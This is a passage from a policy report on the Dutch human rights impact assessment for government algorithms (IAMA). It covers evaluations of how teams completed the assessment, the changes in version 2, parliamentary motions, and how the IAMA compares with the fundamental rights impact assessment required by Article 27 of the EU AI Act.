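Part two, on data and the algorithm, had the largest share of incomplete answers. Some teams skipped questions that seemed to repeat earlier ones. Teams also understood the terms differently. When asked about bias, some discussed the quality of their data, others listed the indicators they used, and others wrote about discrimination. Some answered a question about data quality by naming the person who checks it, without giving the result. The consultants gave credit for information in the accompanying privacy assessments, so the IAMA forms alone were weaker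 than the ratings for this part suggest.

Some answers lacked detail even in the part with the best scores, which covers how officials use the algorithm. Several teams replied "very open" when asked how open they could be about the way the algorithm works. On communication, some teams wrote only that they would publish the algorithm in the Algorithm Register, without considering how the people affected would hear about it.

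### Why teams struggled with fundamental rights

All the organisations found part four the hardest, and the quality varied most there. Most had no human-rights lawyer. Four of the five had hired outside help to learn to think about technology from an ethical perspective, and two were recruiting a data ethicist, but only one could afford advice from a human-rights specialist. Moderators mainly kept the sessions on track, so a team could have a well-run discussion and still not know which legal provisions applied.

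All six privacy assessments were reasonable to excellent, even when the same organisation had filled in its IAMA hastily. Officials have had years of practice with privacy law and can consult guidance from national and European regulators, but they had little equivalent guidance on weighing other fundamental rights. The comparison suggests that officials can write a good assessment when they know the subject and can see what a good answer looks like.

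The necessity test was the one teams most often left incomplete, usually because they had not examined alternatives or ways to reduce the harm. Some defended the algorithm's effectiveness only by comparing it with the old way of working, but an algorithm can improve on a poor procedure and still not achieve its goal. Gaps in earlier answers made this worse, because a team cannot show that it needs an algorithm without defining the problem, or judge whether the benefits justify the harm without establishing how seriously the algorithm affects a right.

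When asked about the algorithm's effects on citizens, teams also tended to describe its advantages for their own work. Group discussion had helped in the earlier parts of the assessment but was less useful here, because participants soon argued from their own position or interests and sometimes turned to the rights that the algorithm might support. Several organisations did not know how to involve the people the algorithm would affect.

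The best IAMAs show that the questions can be answered. They name the relevant rights, link them to specific laws and consider the effects from the point of view of the people concerned. They also give empirical evidence that the algorithm would work and compare the algorithm with other options, including some that involve no technology.

### Good conversations and weak records

All the organisations also told Blijden and colleagues that the IAMA had raised awareness and started an ethical conversation of a kind they had seldom or never had before. This agrees with the pilots, and it doesn't contradict the poor ratings, because participants were judging the discussion while the consultants were judging the written record. In interviews, the consultants also learned that valuable points from the sessions did not always reach the document. An outsider can learn almost nothing from a few keywords,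 though these may be enough to remind participants of what was said.

The people who have to check a decision were usually not present when the team discussed it. If a team discusses three alternatives and writes down none, a court or council cannot tell whether it considered any. They cannot resolve this from participants' praise for the discussion, which also comes from volunteers describing their own experience, with no comparison group.

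Pressing teams for better paperwork could have drawbacks. Blijden and colleagues warn that too much emphasis on efficiency or on one kind of expertise may weaken joint reflection, and that slow and difficult discussions can be useful. One or two specialists might also produce an excellent document in an organisation where nobody else thinks about the issue.

Neither study measured whether algorithms became better or safer. The consultants' interview guide included a question about whether an IAMA had ever led the organisation to conclude that it could not use an algorithm, but their report does not give the answers. Blijden and colleagues describe great reluctance to share IAMAs, some of which contain confidential information. They propose that organisations help adapt good IAMAs for publication so that others can learn from them.

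### What version 2 fixes and leaves open

Utrecht Data School was already revising the IAMA while the consultants were working, and version 2 came out after they had finished their draft, so their report does not cover it. Several changes in version 2 address users' complaints. It separates the manual from the questions, as Straatman had suggested. It also has separate questions for hand-written rules and machine-learning models, which should mean fewer irrelevant questions. The lawyer researches the law between sessions, so the group no longer has to work it out together in the last hour.

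Blijden and colleagues wanted a shorter IAMA with more emphasis on fundamental rights. Version 2 emphasizes rights more, but a team may still have about as many questions to answer, so people who found version 1 too long may not notice much difference.

The IAMA's five parts do not include a pre-scan, so an organisation has to decide by other means whether an algorithm needs an IAMA. Most of the people Blijden and colleagues interviewed said they had no clear criterion for this. Without a clear criterion, an organisation may spend days assessing a harmless algorithm and overlook a dangerous one.

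Involving citizens remains optional, but it is possible in practice, as the list of pilot attendees includes a citizen. A written instruction to consider the citizen's perspective may not be enough, because version 1 already included questions about effects on citizens and teams still answered from the organisation's point of view.

Version 2 offers more help with content, such as examples of light and serious intrusions. Blijden and colleagues recommend adding sample answers and guidelines for particular fields such as fraud, enforcement and education. The data protection authority and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights could help write them. These additions would address the lack of expertise more directly than another revision of the questions, although a small municipality would still need somebody with time to apply the guidelines.

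### Use across government

Evidence from autumn 2026 suggests that many organisations don't get as far as choosing an assessment. The central government audit service (ADR) examined the Algorithm Framework, the ministry's overview of rules and tools, which includes the IAMA. According to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), six of the eight national bodies studied had been largely unaware of the Framework. Employees who develop and manage algorithms found it too complex. Only three of the eight bodies could largely demonstrate that their algorithm complied with EU privacy law, where officials have far more experience than with human rights.

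By April 2026 the Algorithm Register had grown to over 1,300 algorithms from more than 500 public bodies, according to Digital Government, the government's news site on digitalisation. The register has a field for impact assessments, but an entry there does not necessarily refer to an IAMA. For example, the health inspectorate lists only a DPIA for a high-impact algorithm that helps it decide which new care providers to look at first.

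For a second study, the ADR examined 37 entries in the Register from ten national bodies. Gemeente.nu reports that the field for impact assessments was empty in two thirds of them. An organisation may have done an assessment and failed to register it, so a citizen reading the Register could not tell whether these algorithms had been assessed. In the field for considerations, officials had listed almost only advantages, much as the teams in the consultants' study had favoured their own organisation's view.

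Five of the ten bodies had no process for registering purchased algorithms, and two called them a blind spot. It was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register an algorithm. These gaps matter for municipalities, which often buy their software, because an organisation that does not track the algorithms it buys is unlikely to assess them. Open State Foundation had already complained in *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) that public bodies lacked knowledge of their algorithms and control over them, and looked to each other for leadership on transparency.

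Small organisations have the most difficulty. The data protection authority, AP, says this is because they lack the capacity to introduce new technology and manage it at the same time. It has asked the cabinet to invest in tools such as the Framework. Straatman and colleagues proposed a shared pool of trained supervisors, because a small municipality has too few high-risk algorithms to justify training its own.

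In a June 2026 memo, the Interior Ministry (BZK, 2026) set out plans to make the Framework auditable, combine assessment tools where possible and help public bodies share knowledge. The ADR later proposed a decision tree that would show an organisation which requirements apply to its type of algorithm at each stage. If the decision tree also covered the IAMA, it could meet much of the need for the quick scan that participants in the 2023 pilots had requested.

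## From parliamentary motions to the EU AI Act

On 29 March 2022, Dutch lower house members Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz asked the government to make the IAMA compulsory, arguing that this could help prevent the misuse of algorithms (*Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Dekker-Abdulaziz*, 2022). They wanted to require an assessment before anyone used an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and to require publication of the assessments where possible. Their wording covers simple algorithms as well as AI and does not limit the duty to government.

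The house adopted the motion, as state secretary Alexandra van Huffelen confirmed two months later in the Interior Ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022). By then another member, Koekkoek, had proposed that central government test its algorithms for discrimination before using them. Van Huffelen replied that the IAMA could be used for this with high-risk systems. She also cited the Netherlands Court of Audit, which had examined nine algorithms at nine agencies and found flaws in six. The court had picked the nine by risk, so the share of flawed algorithms across government may be lower.

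In a Senate debate on 21 March 2023, the government went further and promised that public bodies would carry out, repeat and publish human-rights assessments of their AI. Three months later, Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023), in *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz*, complained that officials still made little use of the IAMA and the Algorithm Register. This second motion was narrower than the first. It would have made both compulsory only for new high-risk algorithms in central government, so it left out municipalities and would not have required an IAMA for algorithms already in use. It also called for every department to report to parliament each year on progress with the Register.

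### What the cabinet agreed instead

A motion is only a request to the government, even when a majority votes for it. A cabinet that ignores one may lose the house's support, but a court cannot hold a municipality to a motion or to a promise made to the Senate. Imposing a legal duty on every public body would require legislation.

In 2022, the cabinet chose an internal agreement under which central government would examine the effect of new high-risk AI systems on human rights, ahead of the duty in the EU AI Act. State secretary van Marum described the agreement in the Interior Ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* of 18 December 2025. Departments may use the IAMA "or a comparable instrument". The ministry recommends the IAMA through the Algorithm Framework and encourages organisations to publish the results in the Register.

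This falls well short of the 2022 motion. It leaves out municipalities, existing systems and algorithms that are not AI, and publication remains voluntary. Van Marum explained this by saying that public bodies are themselves responsible for using algorithms properly and judging their effect on fundamental rights. That reasonably describes how Dutch government divides its work, but it doesn't explain how the Senate would get the repeated and published assessments it had been promised.

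Van Marum also wrote that the ministry was exploring a more binding assessment for specific types of algorithm. It first had to consult departments, executive agencies, and local and regional governments. He promised to tell the Senate before the end of 2026 whether the assessment would become more binding. "More binding" could mean a law or just a stricter agreement within central government.

### Should the assessment be compulsory?

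A voluntary assessment mostly reaches organisations that already take the problem seriously. An agency that expects awkward findings can skip it. A mandatory assessment would also give lawyers and data protection officers grounds to insist when a project leader says there is no time.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, FRA (2025), found that many developers, sellers and users of AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. It argues that such assessments also lead to better-performing technology. Making assessments a legal duty does not give officials the knowledge to do them, and those who lack it may meet the deadline but produce poor assessments.

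Critics of mandatory assessments worry that they will become box-ticking exercises. The reluctant project managers in Utrecht Data School's ethics workshops are one example. The same worry motivated ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which sets out five phases and is aimed particularly at public authorities. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* describes the guide's aim as meaningful governance rather than formal compliance.

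Experience with the DPIA, which is compulsory, suggests that making an assessment mandatory does not inevitably lead to box-ticking. The six DPIAs that the consultants read were much better than the IAMAs. Guidance from regulators probably helped, but officials would be unlikely to have had so much practice if DPIAs were optional.

A duty also needs a sensible boundary. Gerards and colleagues give the example of a simple algorithm that checks whether somebody has paid a parking fine correctly and then sends a confirmation. It arguably makes a decision about a person, so the 2022 motion could have required a full IAMA for it, and several hours of discussion would be a poor use of a municipality's time. But if the boundary is narrow, officials can argue that their algorithm falls just outside it.

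Duplication is another concern. The Interior Ministry's *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, an annex to a 2026 letter to parliament, notes that a DPIA is already compulsory when an organisation processes personal data to select people automatically by risk. The Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management also has its own AI Impact Assessment. Allowing a "comparable instrument" spares departments from switching tools for no benefit, but without criteria for what counts as comparable, a department could choose a less demanding one.

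The objection that mandatory assessments become box-ticking is strongest when nobody outside the organisation reads them. Teams would have a reason to write proper answers if the assessments were published or if a regulator sent weak ones back. The 2022 motion included publication in the duty, but the cabinet agreed to the duty without it.

### Amnesty's call for a ban

Amnesty International wants a ban on risk profiling by government, where an algorithm estimates who is more likely to break the rules (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*, in the magazine *Binnenlands Bestuur*). It wants public bodies to stop using such systems now, without waiting for the ban. According to the article, there is strikingly little evidence that they work.

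If that is right, many risk profiles should already fail the IAMA's effectiveness test, which requires solid evidence for a serious intrusion. But the team that wants the algorithm also judges the evidence. A ban would take the decision away from that team, though it would also rule out any profile that works and treats people fairly.

The ministry prefers better testing. Its annex describes the Selectiviteitsscan, a tool that the economic policy bureau CPB, Statistics Netherlands and the benefits agency UWV developed in 2025. The tool links UWV's records to data from Statistics Netherlands on characteristics such as sex and migration background. UWV can then check whether an algorithm selects some groups more often than others, without seeing the sensitive data. The developers tested it on an algorithm that UWV uses for people on unemployment benefit.

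The scan can also reveal unequal treatment when officials make the selection themselves. This matters for the argument about a ban, because under a ban somebody would still have to decide which files to check, and officials may be biased too. But it does not address Amnesty's objection about effectiveness, since a profile may select every group equally often and still be useless at finding people who broke the rules.

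### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk AI system. This applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, such as care or public transport. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

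The duty covers the stand-alone high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used in education, recruitment, social benefits and law enforcement. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. If the facts change while the system is in use, the deployer has to update the information.

An FRIA has six required elements. Version 2 of the IAMA marks the relevant questions with an icon, and Gerards and colleagues explain the links in their notes. The table shows where a team would find each element.

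| Article 27 element | Section of version 2 | What the team describes |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Processes in which the deployer will use the system | 1.1 and 3.1 | The goal, the work process and the decisions that depend on the output |
| (b) Period and frequency of use | 3.1 | How long and how often the organisation will use the system |
| (c) People and groups likely to be affected | 3.5 | Everyone who will feel the effects, with extra attention to vulnerable groups |
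| (d) Specific risks of harm to them | 3.5 | Harm such as financial loss or dismissal, and who would suffer it |
| (e) Human oversight | 3.2 and 3.4 | What employees do and how far they can depart from the output |
| (f) Measures if the risks materialise | 3.4 | Responsibilities within the organisation, corrective steps and complaints |

The IAMA therefore covers all six elements, though a team has to answer the marked questions with the Act in mind. For element (a), the team must also show that the work process prevents staff from using the system for other purposes. For element (d), it must consider the provider's information, so it needs the instructions for use. A deployer that departs from the intended use may take on the provider's much heavier obligations.

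After the assessment, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority, the regulator that supervises AI systems, and submits a completed template. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for approval, and it does not itself require publication. Sending the results to an outside regulator is still a big change from the Dutch agreement. How closely the regulator reads them will depend on its staff and priorities.

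In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer organisation CECU criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for active participation and more effective transparency. The list of elements partly supports this criticism, because it requires a deployer to name the groups that the system is likely to affect, but not to talk to them.

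### Where the IAMA goes further, and where it stops

The IAMA also covers algorithms that are not AI. If an expert writes a rule that flags any file with more than three administrative errors in the past year, Article 27 probably does not apply, because no model learned the rule from data. If the agency instead trained a model on old fraud cases, it would be using AI and might need an FRIA. The person whose file gets flagged may face the same investigation in both cases. Gerards and colleagues recommend an IAMA whenever there is a reasonable chance that an algorithm affects fundamental rights, whatever its legal category.

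The larger difference is that nothing in Article 27's list requires the organisation to consider whether it needs the system, whether a milder method would work or whether the benefits justify the harm. The list's six elements link only to parts one and three of the IAMA. A deployer could describe its process, list the risks, arrange a complaints procedure and satisfy the list without considering a solution other than AI. Part four of the IAMA requires the team to consider such alternatives, unless existing law already settles the matter.

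Dutch public bodies still have to answer these questions, because the constitution and human-rights treaties require them to justify any infringement. Leaving necessity out of the FRIA does not make an unnecessary system lawful, but the regulator may receive a complete form with no argument for using the system.

The IAMA also includes questions about effects that are hard to see in one project. A single government chatbot may do little harm, for instance, but if every public body replaces its staff with chatbots, citizens may find government less humane and harder to reach. Article 27 concerns the deployer's use of a particular system, so an FRIA could easily miss this kind of effect.

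Completing an IAMA does not change whether a system is legally high-risk. Gerards and colleagues refer teams to a separate decision aid for that classification, and they consider the definition of AI itself unsettled. The IAMA's group discussion also cannot measure indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral characteristic, such as a postcode, acts as a substitute for ethnicity. Measuring it requires data and statistical tests like the Selectiviteitsscan.

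In 2026 the Interior Ministry and other organisations were also working with the Dutch standards institute NEN on an agreement about how to test profiling algorithms for bias. The agreement concerns profiling algorithms that fall outside the AI Act, which no European standard will cover.

### The talk in the European Parliament

Schäfer and Muis presented the IAMA in Brussels while the EU institutions were negotiating the final text of the Act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, had invited them to a Greens/EFA event. According to Utrecht University's *Utrecht Data School was invited to the European Parliament*, they offered the tool as inspiration for the fundamental rights impact assessment that the Act would probably contain. Van Huffelen and the Czech deputy prime minister, Ivan Bartoš, also spoke.

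The talk shows that some politicians saw the Dutch tool as a useful example, but there is no good reason to conclude that the IAMA shaped Article 27. Negotiators were already discussing an assessment when Schäfer and Muis spoke, and the final article lacks the IAMA's most distinctive part, the step-by-step test of whether an intrusion on a right is justified. The close match between the six elements and version 2 isn't evidence of influence either, because the developers revised the IAMA to fit the law.

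### A later deadline and a European form

The FRIA duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, moved it to 2 December 2027. The European Commission proposed the package in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Fazlioglu recounts in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. When van Marum wrote to the Senate, he still expected the duty to begin in August 2026. The delay gives public bodies sixteen more months to prepare, but the Netherlands must rely on its own agreement for longer.

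Older systems may get even more time. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk rules generally apply to a system that was on the market before December 2027 only if it is substantially modified afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified. Many Dutch algorithms are already in use, so for some of them the IAMA may remain the most relevant assessment for years.

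The Omnibus also changed how the FRIA relates to the DPIA. In the original wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 27*, the FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already meets some of the obligations. The amended article lets the deployer refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA, which should save work.

In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-society groups, welcomes the survival of the FRIA, which others had pressed lawmakers to weaken or remove, but warns that cross-references could become a shortcut that reduces it to data protection. The amended text contains some protection, because a deployer can use the DPIA only for obligations it already meets, and all six elements of the FRIA remain compulsory. In practice, though, a busy official may copy a section about data security and fail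 to consider applicants who cannot find out why the system rejected them, and a regulator would have to notice the omission.

Much will depend on the official template. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps carry out the Act, published a draft on 16 November 2026. The Dutch ministry had expected it in the middle of the year. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft follows the structure of Article 27 and comes with an explanatory notice. FRA contributed to the draft. Deployers had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer to test it on one of their own systems, and the public can comment until 15 January 2027.

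Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, so a Dutch public body will not be able to send its regulator an IAMA instead, even if it contains all six elements. It can transfer its answers to the template and keep the IAMA as the record of why it thought the system necessary. The ministry plans an online IAMA form, combined where possible with the forms for the DPIA and the FRIA, so that officials do not have to do the same work twice.

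The Dutch data protection authority (AP) advised organisations in August 2026 to start practising. According to Monterie, the AP expects this to give them a better view of the AI systems they use. It also announced a pilot in which participants would work with the European template and receive feedback. Registration closed on 21 September. The AP is the intended supervisor for most high-risk AI systems in the Netherlands, so participants can learn what the regulator considers a good answer before they have to submit one.
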